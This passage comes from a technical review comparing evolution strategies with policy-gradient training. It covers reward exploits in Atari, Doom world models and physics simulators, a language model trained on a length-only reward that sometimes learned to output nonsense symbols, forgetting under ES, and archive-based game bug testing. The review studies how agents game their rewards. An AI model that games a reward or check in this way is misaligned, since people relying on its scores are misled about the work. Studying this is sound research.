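They then trained networks of about 167,000 parameters to control the simulated humanoid, using ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO. Once the networks had reached similar rewards, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the parameters and ran them again. The networks trained by ES kept considerably more of their reward than those trained by the other two methods.

The result supports the first half of the argument that ES resists exploits, which is that ES selects for behaviours that survive parameter noise. It does not establish the second half, that exploits are usually more fragile than intended behaviour, because the humanoids in the robustness test were walking as intended. Some exploits are very robust. For example, a humanoid that collects its bonus by standing still probably has many neighbours in parameter space that also stand still. The test also measured robustness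 only to the kind of variation ES had trained against, so it gives no reason to expect robustness to other kinds.

The Q\*bert network shows that an exploit can tolerate noise in a network's parameters and still be sensitive to how an episode starts. Canonical ES moved towards the blinking exploit by averaging noisy copies of the network, so the exploit must have worked for many of them. Yet the final network triggered it in only 8 of 30 test episodes, which differed only in the number of idle moves at the start.

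The training procedure only weakly favored networks that triggered the bug more reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues scored each copy on a single episode. If the copies triggered the bug as often as the final network did, about 213 of the 798 would have done so in each generation, more than enough to fill the 50 parent places. The parents' ranking would then have depended mostly on how many points each collected after triggering the bug. A copy that could trigger it from more starting positions would still have been more likely to reach the top 50, but the copies that failed would have been discarded without harming the search.

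Averaging the raw scores would not have removed this exploit either. If a success scores 970,000 points, a failure scores 6,500, and the reliable play of the team's middle run scores 16,673, the exploit has the higher average when it works in more than about 1.1 percent of episodes. Averaging protects against an unreliable exploit only when the gain from a success is modest compared with the loss from a failure.

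Chrabaszcz and colleagues found the same weakness in other games, reporting that both ES versions they tested often find solutions "not robust to the noise in the domain". Their best Breakout network averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158. On Pong, where a perfect score is 21, one network trained with canonical ES averaged 11.2 with a standard deviation of 17.8, so it must have played well from some starts and badly from others. But the three networks that OpenAI's version trained on Pong scored 21 in every test, so parameter noise does not always leave a network sensitive to its starting position.

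### Making the environment less predictable

On Atari, the clearest demonstration of an exploit that depends on a predictable environment comes from a program called the Brute. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) used it in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, which also recommends how to test Atari agents. The Brute builds a tree of the action sequences it has tried and their returns, then repeats and extends the best ones. This search is *open-loop*, meaning that the actions do not depend on what the game shows. Because the emulator has no randomness, the Brute can score well on some games without learning anything about how to play.

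To prevent this, Machado and colleagues recommended *sticky actions*, in which the emulator has a 25 percent chance at each frame of repeating the previous action. The Brute's scores fell sharply under this rule, while DQN, which reacts to the screen, lost much less.

Sticky actions disrupt exact timing much more than general strategy. If an exploit needs 10 changes of action, each on one particular frame, the chance that all 10 happen on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent. But most agents hold an action for four frames, and the chance that a new action misses all four is only 0.4 percent. Even in a plan with 300 changes, there is a 31 percent chance that every new action takes effect for at least one frame. Sticky actions would therefore remove an exploit that depends on single frames, but could leave one that tolerates short delays.

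In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) describe a case in which the amount of randomness determined whether an exploit worked. They trained a neural network to imitate a scenario from the shooting game Doom where the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters at the far end of a room. They then evolved a controller, a linear policy with about 1,000 parameters, that played only inside this learned imitation. They used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the size and shape of its noise.

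The controller exploited a flaw in the learned model of the game that the real game does not have. In some episodes it moved in ways that stopped the monsters from firing at all, and when a fireball did begin to form, it could make the fireball disappear by moving in certain ways. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which gave it more to manipulate than the screen image would have.

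Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation less predictable by raising its *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model samples what happens next. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and the scenario counts as solved at an average score of 750.

| Temperature | Score inside the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
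| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored almost perfectly inside the model and slightly worse than random play outside it, because the model tended to stay in a state where the monsters never fired. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller could no longer rely on this flaw and learned to dodge. At 1.30, scores fell both inside and outside the model, presumably because the model had become too chaotic to learn from.

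The search used parameter noise at every temperature and averaged each candidate's fitness over 16 episodes. Neither stopped the controller from exploiting the flaw at low temperature, because the flaw appeared in episode after episode and nearby controllers could exploit it too. Only a change to the environment made the exploit fail often enough to lower a candidate's average fitness. Ha and Schmidhuber did not include a policy-gradient agent in the comparison, but nothing about the flaw suggests that one would have avoided it.

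### A language model rewarded only for short answers

Qiu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of how ES and a policy-gradient method respond to a reward that both can exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, to give concise answers. For an answer *y* and the shortest correct answer *s*, the reward was

$$R=-\big|\,\mathrm{len}(y)-\mathrm{len}(s)\,\big|$$

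where len counts characters. The reward does not check whether the answer is right. The training set had only two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, so any single character earned full marks. The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The listed answer is "No", although the premises imply yes, and a reply of "Yes" would have lost only one point for its extra letter.

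ES used 30 noisy copies per update and GRPO used groups of 30 answers, so both produced the same number of answers per prompt over 1,000 updates. Qiu and colleagues repeated each setting four times. They tested the trained models on eight other simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, sampling 20 answers to each.

Besides the reward, they measured the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how much the model's token probabilities have changed. They treated a low value as a sign that the model had kept its earlier abilities. GRPO can include a penalty on this divergence, weighted by β, but ES was run without one. They tried 11 values of β from 0 to 1 and reported only settings with an average reward above 0.85, out of a maximum of 1.

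| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

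GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols instead of words when the penalty was zero or very small. A larger penalty prevented this. ES produced no such strings in any run, although its reward was as high or higher. The better ES setting matched the best GRPO setting on reward with about half the divergence.

The averages exclude the runs that produced nonsense, which probably explains why GRPO appears to have diverged least when nothing penalized divergence. ES was also more consistent than GRPO. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's standard deviation in reward was 15.5 times that of ES, but they compare the most variable GRPO setting with the least variable ES setting. Comparing the least variable GRPO setting with the most variable ES setting gives a ratio of about five.

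GRPO needed strong optimization either to succeed or to exploit the reward. With learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶, its rewards stayed close to the untrained model's at every penalty β. Its most common reward approached the maximum only with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0 or 0.01, the same settings that produced nonsense. Qiu and colleagues note that such settings often break the model. ES reached the same rewards without breaking the model, so weaker optimization is unlikely to be why it avoided the exploit.

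One of their two explanations is that GRPO adds noise at every token, which raises the chance of sampling a single token that hacks the reward. This is plausible. If a short nonsense answer has a probability of one in 100,000, sampling 30 answers to each of two prompts in each of 1,000 updates gives a 45 percent chance of producing it at least once. The ES copies always chose their most probable token, so they would never produce a rare symbol unless a perturbation made it the most probable.

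This explanation works only because the exploit is so short. It also does not explain why training would produce nonsense rather than a bare "8", which earns the same reward and is surely more likely to begin with. GRPO does not favour either answer, but a small penalty on divergence would favour "8", which fits the finding that a β of 0.0167 was enough.

The other explanation is that ES optimizes a whole distribution of networks, and a hacked solution usually does not have good solutions around it. Qiu and colleagues cite the robustness work by Lehman, Chen and colleagues for this, but they do not report perturbing any of the hacked models. Adding noise to the parameters of a hacked GRPO model and measuring how fast its reward falls would test the explanation and take little compute. The result isn't obvious, because a model that answers every question with the same symbol is doing something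 much simpler than one that gives eight different correct answers, so its behaviour could be more robust.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest that parameter noise smooths a jagged reward landscape better than token noise does, but they say direct evidence is still missing.

The experiment is too small to support a general claim. It used one model and one reward, and the exploit needed only a few odd tokens. There were eight ES runs across the two settings in the table. If GRPO cheated in one run in four (the paper says only "sometimes") and ES cheated at the same rate, eight ES runs would show no cheating about 10 percent of the time. The main measures were reward and divergence, so a fluent but wrong short answer would not have counted as hacking, even though it exploits the same gap in the reward.

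Despite this, the paper's impact statement calls ES "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking" than reinforcement learning. The word "inherently" seems too strong, since an ES found both Q\*bert exploits. Qiu and colleagues' slides for ICML 2026 still list less reward hacking among the advantages of ES, with the conciseness task as the only relevant experiment. No independent replication of that result seems to have appeared. The follow-up studies of 2026 have looked instead at what else changes in a model trained with ES.

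### Forgetting and drift

Averaging over parameter noise protects only the behaviour that the reward measures. If a skill has no effect on the reward, a perturbed copy that loses it ranks as high as one that keeps it. Researchers disagree about whether ES therefore damages a language model's other abilities.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Countdown number puzzle, using ES in some runs and GRPO in others, and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Under ES, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best value. The HellaSwag score stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 updates, the ES model's parameters had moved about 1,000 times as far from their starting values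 as the GRPO model's had.

The results from Abdi and colleagues also cast doubt on the GRPO scores that Qiu and colleagues used for comparison. On Countdown, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 15.2 percent with ES, close to Qiu and colleagues' 16.8 percent. With GRPO it reached 37.6 percent, more than twice the best policy-gradient score in the earlier paper. Abdi and colleagues suggest differences in implementation, settings or evaluation as possible reasons. If such details affect GRPO's accuracy this much, they may also affect its tendency to produce nonsense.

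Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain the large movement. Consider a direction in parameter space that has no effect on the reward. The rewards and the noise are then unrelated, so each update moves the network by a random amount with variance α²/*N*, where α is the learning rate and *N* the number of copies. Over *T* updates and *d* such directions, the expected squared distance is

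$$\|\Delta\theta\|^2=\frac{\alpha^2\,d\,T}{N}$$

The formula fits their experiment well. They trained a Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn, using 100 updates per task, 30 copies and a learning rate of 0.00075. The middle column shows the formula's result for those settings if no parameter affected the reward.

| After training on | Distance predicted for a pure random walk | Distance under ES | Distance under GRPO |
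|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| Reading comprehension | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

Almost all the movement under ES is therefore random drift, and the part that improves the task is too small to see in the total. ES and GRPO still reached similar accuracy. When Hoy and colleagues mixed the parameters of the two models in various proportions, the mixtures performed about as well as the originals, although the two updates pointed in almost unrelated directions. On these tasks, at least, ES had not found a separate kind of solution, cut off from GRPO's by a region of poor performance.

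The effects on other abilities were mixed. Over the four tasks, the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent under ES and rose to 78.3 under GRPO. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 under GRPO. With 300 updates per task, ES scored higher than GRPO on every task trained alone, but when the tasks were trained in sequence, the model trained with ES lost much of what it had learned on the earlier ones.

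Hoy and colleagues found only partial support for the low KL divergence that Qiu and colleagues reported for ES. Training on Countdown alone produced a divergence on that task of 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO, which agrees with the conciseness result. But training on mathematics then shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 under ES and only 0.01 under GRPO. They conclude ES's advantage "is not universal". Across three repetitions, the shift on other tasks averaged 53 percent of the shift on the trained task for ES and 23 percent for GRPO, with wide variation between the ES runs. Qiu and colleagues measured divergence on eight questions much like the two they trained on, so their test could easily have missed this kind of change.

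Ba and colleagues disagree that ES causes broad forgetting. They trained three models on school mathematics and tested them on five other tasks, with 32 attempts per question. Each model's average score on those tasks rose under ES and fell under GRPO. Ba and colleagues attribute the decline that Abdi and colleagues saw to overfitting, since that study used 200 training examples, one model and one test of earlier abilities. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so overfitting could also explain their MMLU result.

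Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, since the scores Ba and colleagues report for a single attempt per question give a different ranking. Averaged over the five other tasks, ES changed the three models' scores by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points, and GRPO changed them by +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9. GRPO was slightly better for every model, as in the other two studies, but neither method caused a loss close to 10 percent. The size of the training set and the number of updates seem to matter more than the drift itself. If so, ES should be most likely to damage unmeasured abilities in conditions like those of the conciseness experiment, which had two training prompts and 1,000 updates.

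## Searches that keep an archive, and their use in game testing

An evolution strategy (ES) keeps one set of parameters and no record of its earlier behaviours. If training moves it away from an exploit, it can return only by chance, and the same is true of ordinary policy-gradient training. An archive keeps a record of earlier behaviours. Researchers have added archives to both kinds of method, which makes it possible to ask whether the archive or the training method led to an odd discovery.

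### One parent and hundreds of copies

An ES population is less varied than the word "population" suggests. The 798 copies in the Q\*bert experiment were all noisy versions of one network. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes such a population as a single Gaussian distribution whose centre moves while its width stays fixed. The copies help to estimate which way the centre should move, but they cannot pursue two very different strategies for long.

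A genetic algorithm keeps separate networks, but selection soon makes them close relatives. For example, 20 of 1,000 networks might become parents in each generation. Even if those 20 were chosen at random, they would typically all descend from a single network that lived about 40 generations earlier. Differences in score usually shorten that time. An unusual network that scores slightly too low to be selected leaves no descendants, even if a few more mutations would have led it to a bug.

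### Novelty search

Novelty search rewards a network for behaving differently from earlier ones. The researcher first chooses a *behaviour characterization*, a list of numbers that summarizes what an agent did in an episode. For a walking robot, it might be the position where the robot ended up. The archive stores these summaries, and the novelty of a network with parameters θ is its average distance from the *k* most similar summaries in the archive:

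$$N(\theta)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert b(\theta)-b_j\rVert$$

Here *b*(θ) is the network's own summary and the *b*ⱼ are its nearest neighbours in the archive.

Conti and colleagues combined this measure with ES in a method called NS-ES. It keeps five networks, each the centre of its own search. In each round, the program picks one at random, with more novel networks more likely to be picked. It makes noisy copies of that network, runs them and applies the usual ES update with novelty in place of the return. The updated network replaces the old one, and the program adds its behaviour to an archive that all five share. As the archive fills, familiar behaviours get lower novelty scores, so the updates push the networks towards new behaviours.

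The archive in NS-ES holds descriptions of behaviour, not the networks that produced them. The search can therefore avoid repeating earlier behaviour, but it cannot go back to an earlier network and continue from there. The program separately saves the network with the highest average reward and returns it at the end.

Two variants train on reward as well as novelty. NSR-ES ranks the copies by reward and by novelty, then gives the two rankings equal weight. NSRA-ES starts with reward alone, shifts weight towards novelty when the score stops improving, and shifts it back once the score rises again.

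Selecting for novelty can help find bugs that give no reward until the last step, because the search can favour a near miss that differs from earlier behaviour. This works only if the behaviour characterization records the relevant difference. A robot's final position, for example, would not distinguish a normal walk from one in which a foot briefly went through the floor.

### A trap for a walking robot, and 12 Atari games

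Conti and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated humanoid that started in front of a small three-sided enclosure. The reward was the distance travelled forward, but walking straight ahead led into the enclosure. In all 10 runs, the humanoid trained with ES walked in and got stuck.

NS-ES avoided the trap but made slow progress because it explored in every direction. NSR-ES earned significantly more reward than ES or NS-ES. NSRA-ES walked into the trap at first, then gave novelty more weight until it escaped, and finished with the highest reward of the four. Some of the benefit may have come from keeping five networks, since the program could shift its effort to the others when one got stuck, but Conti and colleagues did not measure this effect separately.

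In an open space, the humanoid learned to walk in every run when trained for novelty alone, although plain ES reached a higher reward. The humanoid had to walk to reach new places, so the behaviour characterization was already aligned with the task.

For Atari, Conti and colleagues summarized each episode by the contents of the console's 128 bytes of memory at every step, though the networks saw only the screen. The table shows the five games on which ES had settled on a mediocre strategy early in training. Noisy DQN is DQN with parameter noise for exploration, and A3C+ is the policy-gradient method A3C with a bonus for rarely seen screens. Each evolutionary score is the median of five runs.

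| Game | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES | Noisy DQN | A3C+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 872 | 806 | 877 | 906 | 20,793 | 5,992 |
| Freeway | 31.1 | 22.8 | 32.3 | 32.9 | 32 | 27.3 |
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 | 753 | 507 |
| Q\*bert | 1,075 | 1,234 | 1,400 | 1,350 | 15,545 | 15,805 |
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 | 2,282 | 2,274 |

NSR-ES beat ES on all five games. In Seaquest, ES never learned to surface for air, while NS-ES learned to do so in every run. NSRA-ES failed in Seaquest because it adjusted the balance between reward and novelty only every 50 generations. When Conti and colleagues changed this to every 10 generations, it matched NSR-ES. On games where ES had not got stuck, NSR-ES's equal weighting of reward and novelty usually lowered the score.

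The Q\*bert result shows that rewarding novelty does not always lead a search to exploit bugs. Both of the game's known exploits prolong an episode, and longer episodes tend to rate higher on this measure of novelty, so novelty would have given the search an added reason to pursue them. Yet the median score stayed at or below 1,400, so neither exploit took hold in at least three of the five runs of each method.

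A3C+ also has a form of novelty bonus, so the table is one of the few comparisons of evolution and a policy gradient in which both include an aid to exploration. NSR-ES did better on three of the five games and A3C+ on two, but the evolutionary methods used about 2 billion frames and the others 200 million. Conti and colleagues write that Noisy DQN beat every ES variant on only three of their 12 games and A3C+ on only two, but according to their own scores, each did so on five.

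### MAP-Elites and gaits without foot contact

MAP-Elites stores complete solutions. The researcher divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells. For a six-legged robot, the cells might be based on how long each foot touches the ground. With five ranges per foot, the grid has 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. The program fills some cells with random solutions. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of its solution, runs the result and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. It stores the new solution there if the cell is empty or if the new solution scores higher than the existing one.

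Solutions therefore compete only within their own cell. One that scores a tenth as much as the best in the archive keeps its place as long as nothing in its cell scores higher, and it can produce descendants at any time. This protects a weak exploit that a genetic algorithm would discard. But an exploit that shares a cell with a higher-scoring ordinary behaviour is lost, so the choice of cells matters as much as in novelty search. The basic algorithm also scores each candidate only once, so a network that triggered an unreliable bug by luck can stay in its cell indefinitely.

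Evolutionary search and policy-gradient training have both produced gaits with little or no foot contact. Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method, and found a way for their robot to walk on its elbows. Sumeet Batra and colleagues used PPGA (proximal policy gradient arborescence), which relies on policy gradients, and got a humanoid that slid on its hip, its feet almost never touching the ground.

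PPGA uses PPO to estimate how to change a network so that it earns more reward, and how to change it so that each foot touches the ground more or less often. It creates new networks by combining these changes in different proportions, and keeps the results in an archive similar to that of MAP-Elites. The two searches improved their candidates in different ways, but both kept an archive divided by foot contact, with room for a gait that barely uses the feet. The archive is a better explanation for why both found such a gait than the choice between mutation and gradients.

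These two cases are not a controlled experiment, because the robots differed and neither case includes a run of the same training method without an archive. PPGA is also not a pure policy-gradient method, since it uses an evolution strategy to adjust the mixtures. A gradient-trained agent may not need an archive to find such a gait. Plappert and colleagues trained HalfCheetah robots with action noise and no archive, and the robots flipped onto their backs and wiggled forward.

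### Returning to a saved position

Go-Explore, the method from *First return, then explore*, keeps an archive of the game situations it has reached. It groups similar situations into cells, for example by shrinking the screen to a coarse image. For each cell, it stores the best route found so far and a saved copy of the game at that point. In each round, it picks a cell, favouring those it has visited less often, reloads the saved game, and explores from there with random actions. It adds any new cell to the archive. A new route to a known cell replaces the old one if it has a higher score, or an equal score in fewer steps.

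This form of the search explores without learning, with neither an evolving network nor a policy gradient. Another version, for programs that cannot reload a saved game, keeps the same kind of archive but uses PPO, a policy-gradient method, to train a network to return to a chosen cell.

Saving progress greatly improves the odds of completing a long sequence. In the earlier example of 20 unusual moves in a row at 5 percent each, an agent with action noise would need about 10²⁶ attempts. If the program can save the game after each correct move, it needs about 20 tries per move, or 400 in all:

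$$\frac{1}{p^{n}}\ \text{attempts without saving}\qquad\qquad\frac{n}{p}\ \text{attempts with saving}$$

The second figure assumes that the program always continues from the furthest point. If the archive also holds 1,000 other cells and the program chooses evenly among them, the total rises to about 400,000, which is still feasible.

Saving the game at intermediate steps doesn't help if those steps all look alike. When an agent pushes against a wall 20 times, the screen may not change. Every push then leads back to the same cell, so the program wouldn't save the game after the tenth one. The method might work better for the blinking bug in Q\*bert, because the program could save the game just before the end of the level and try thousands of variations on the last second. An ordinary agent has to complete the level again for each attempt.

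Engineers face a similar problem when they look for rare failures in safety-critical systems. *Adaptive stress testing* searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that causes one. In 2020, Mark Koren and Mykel Kochenderfer simulated an autonomous car approaching a pedestrian who was crossing the road. Earlier searches had relied on hints, such as extra reward for bringing the car closer to the pedestrian. Without such hints, Go-Explore found failures in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve. This result is evidence for keeping an archive, but not for evolutionary search, which the comparison did not include.

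In 2022, Cong Lu, Raluca Georgescu and Johan Verwey used Go-Explore to search commercial-style 3D game worlds for places where a player could fall through the floor or get stuck in a wall. Go-Explore reached more of the map than more complicated methods, including reinforcement learning with a curiosity bonus, and covered a 1.5 km by 1.5 km world within 10 hours on one machine. They chose promising starting points using the game's navigation mesh, its built-in map of where characters can walk.

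### Counting bugs in commercial games

Game companies want to find bugs, so their experiments can report bug counts, while the Atari literature has mostly anecdotes. A tester needs a way to reach unusual situations and an *oracle*, a check for whether the game has gone wrong. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the two can be separate. A search might trigger a bug thousands of times unnoticed if no oracle checks for it.

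The best-known evolutionary tester is Wuji. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) examined 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games to build it, and designed four oracles for detecting bugs. Wuji starts with a population of random networks and gives each one two scores, for progress towards winning and for exploring the game. Its evolutionary part keeps a varied set of networks that balance these aims, and the policy-gradient method A2C trains them to play better. Zheng and colleagues ran it on one simple game and two commercial ones, where it found three bugs the developers had not known about.

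Wuji uses two scores because many bugs lie beyond a difficult part of the game that an agent can get past only by playing well, while others require behaviour that a good player would avoid. Since Wuji combines evolution with a policy gradient, its success alone does not show which of them found the bugs.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) report the largest comparison in *GBGallery*. They collected 76 real bugs from five games by the Chinese company NetEase and put them back into working versions of the games. They then compared Wuji with random play, DQN, A2C, and A2C with a curiosity bonus, which gives extra reward for unfamiliar situations. Each method had five 12-hour runs per game. The table shows the average number of bugs found per run, converted from their percentages.

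| Game and number of bugs | Random play | DQN | A2C | A2C with curiosity | Wuji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever Basketball, 21 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Justice Online, 11 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| A Chinese Ghost Story, 9 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Tower Defense, 24 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Tank, 11 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| **All games, 76** | **11.4** | **14.2** | **12.6** | **17.2** | **17.6** |
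| Average share of game states reached | 43% | 45% | 42% | 52% | 50% |

Wuji found about five more bugs than plain A2C, but only 0.4 more, out of 76, than A2C with curiosity, which uses no evolution. That second difference is far too small to matter with only five runs. The two best methods both seek out unfamiliar situations, and this, rather than evolution, seems to explain most of their advantage over plain A2C.

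The experiment does not show how much evolution contributes, because it includes no method that uses evolution without reinforcement learning, and none that keeps Wuji's exploration score but drops its population. The methods also need different amounts of computation, so they may have played different amounts in the same number of hours. Four of the six people who built GBGallery had also worked on Wuji, so the comparison is not independent. Outsiders have had trouble making their own comparisons. The developers of a rival tool, described in *A Lightweight Approach of Human-Like Playtesting* (2021), asked for Wuji but could not obtain it.

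Reward sometimes steered the trained agents away from bugs. In Tower Defense, two bugs appeared only after the player had destroyed every tower. The agents gained reward for building towers and lost it for destroying them, so only random play found these two. In Justice Online, random play found four bugs that no other method did, because the trained agents completed their task before reaching them. Other bugs took skill to reach. Some special moves in Tower Defense become available only in the last 45 seconds, and random play never triggered the bugs in those moves.

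Every method missed the same 36 of the 76 bugs in every run. Li and colleagues attribute this to the vast number of possible game states and the unusual conditions that many bugs require. One bug in Tank, for example, lets a healing skill also heal enemies, but tanks that get close enough to an enemy to trigger it usually die first. The share of a game's code that a method ran was a poor indicator of how many bugs it found, since most methods ran the easily reached parts within half an hour. The share of game states reached was a better indicator in four of the five games.

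A simpler test in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2022) shows how much the details of a program can affect such counts. The test used a maze from the Wuji study, a 20-by-20 grid with 25 artificial bugs. An agent finds a bug by stepping on its square, but gets no reward for it. Some of the bugs lie inside walls or outside the maze, where the agent loses a point and the game ends.

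Nouwou Mindom and colleagues switched off Wuji's evolutionary part, leaving only its own version of A2C, and compared it with versions of A2C, PPO and DQN from public software libraries. Each tester played for 4 million steps, and the team averaged 10 runs. Wuji's A2C found 19 percent fewer bugs than the library versions of A2C and PPO. This gap between two versions of A2C is much larger than the 2 percent gap between Wuji and A2C with curiosity in GBGallery.

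DQN found 88 to 98 percent fewer bugs than Wuji's A2C, depending on the library. It reached about 9 or 10 percent of the maze, compared with about 45 percent for the library versions of A2C and PPO, and most of the bugs it found were in invalid positions. None of the library agents reached the goal. Gradient-trained methods can therefore differ from one another more than Wuji differs from curiosity-driven A2C, so a result reported only as "reinforcement learning" could be hard to interpret without knowing the algorithm.

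The team did not run Wuji with its evolutionary part switched on, so this study does not measure what evolution adds either. No study described here compares evolution with a policy gradient under the same exploration bonus and for the same number of game steps. Such a test would take fairly little compute on the maze. A researcher could train one group of networks by mutation and selection and another with A2C, reward both for reaching new squares, and count the bugs each group finds in 4 million steps.

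### From coverage to exploits

Much of the other work on game testing uses reinforcement learning and measures how much of a game the agents reach. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues at Electronic Arts rewarded agents for novelty in a complex 3D map (*Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2021). The agents learned the difficult movements needed to reach the map's various areas, a task on which earlier exploration methods had done poorly. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues used several cooperating curiosity-driven agents (*Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, 2025). On levels of a 3D game, these agents covered more than a single agent did by three different measures, and took less time.

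Evolution can also select for code coverage. *Neuroevolution-Based Generation of Tests and Oracles for Games* (2022) describes a tester that evolves networks to play small games well enough to reach each part of the code. It then uses the trained networks as oracles, checking whether they respond in surprising ways to a changed version of the game. On average, the tester detected more than 65 percent of the small faults that the researchers had inserted. That result is weak evidence of how it would do on NetEase's bugs, which came from much larger commercial games.

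Language models now offer a third approach. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) criticizes testers such as Wuji for needing long training and carefully designed rewards, and for learning to pursue short-term reward without understanding the game's tasks. A language model can read a quest description and notice when the result doesn't match it. On the *GBQA* benchmark, however, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, found only 48 percent of the bugs that researchers had planted. GBQA's games and bugs differ from those in GBGallery, so the higher percentage does not show that language models are better testers.

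Most of these experiments count a bug as soon as the game enters the faulty state. They measure how often a method reaches bugs, but not whether training then makes the faulty behaviour more common. Many of the bugs, such as an incorrect number on the screen in Tower Defense, give no reward, so a score-seeking agent has no reason to return to them.

Testers can also look specifically for exploits. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) let testers define the reward, and its agents found exploits in first-person-shooter scenarios as well as increasing coverage. The closest match to the Q\*bert case is *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a study of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Its developers wanted to find ways of scoring goals that work suspiciously often. A single agent trained to score might just repeat one such trick, so they pursued the aim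 of quality diversity with reinforcement learning, training agents to behave differently from one another while still scoring as reliably as possible.

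## Simulator exploits on record from both methods

Most researchers who reported an exploit were not looking for one. Their reports cover both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning, and the exploits range from using errors caused by a simulator's time steps to using stray radio signals in a laboratory.

### Free energy from simulated physics

Karl Sims first tried to evolve swimming creatures in a simulator that used the Euler method, the simplest way to advance simulated physics in small time steps. It bases each update only on the positions, speeds and forces at the start of the step. Lehman and colleagues report that this worked well for ordinary motion, but errors could build up when body parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

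A weight on a spring shows where such extra energy can come from. Let *x* be the weight's distance from its resting point, *v* its speed, *h* the time step and ω the rate of oscillation in radians per second. The Euler method sets the new distance to *x* + *hv* and the new speed to *v* − *h*ω²*x*, which gives

$$(v-h\omega^2x)^2+\omega^2(x+hv)^2=(1+h^2\omega^2)\,(v^2+\omega^2x^2)$$

The last bracket is proportional to the weight's energy. Without friction it should stay constant, but here it grows by a factor of 1 + *h*²ω² at every step. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that oscillates once a second gains about 4 percent in energy each second. At ten oscillations a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold each second. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the calculation shows why fast twitching could score so much higher than ordinary swimming. It also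 suggests that the reward rose gradually with twitching speed, so either kind of search could have improved the exploit a little at a time.

When Sims selected for jumping, he found another bug, in the collision-handling code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air. After Sims fixed these bugs, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the intended physics.

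Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the time step according to body size, using smaller steps for robots with more cells, which it treated as less stable. Robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected any contact. The upward force that corrected the overlap gave the robots extra energy, and they moved quickly across the ground by vibrating.

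A longer time step can increase this energy sharply. A cell falling at one metre per second sinks up to one millimetre into the ground in a 0.001-second step, and up to ten millimetres in a 0.01-second step. If the ground pushes back like a spring, sinking ten times as deep stores 100 times the energy. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, changed the time-step calculation and increased the damping at the ground.

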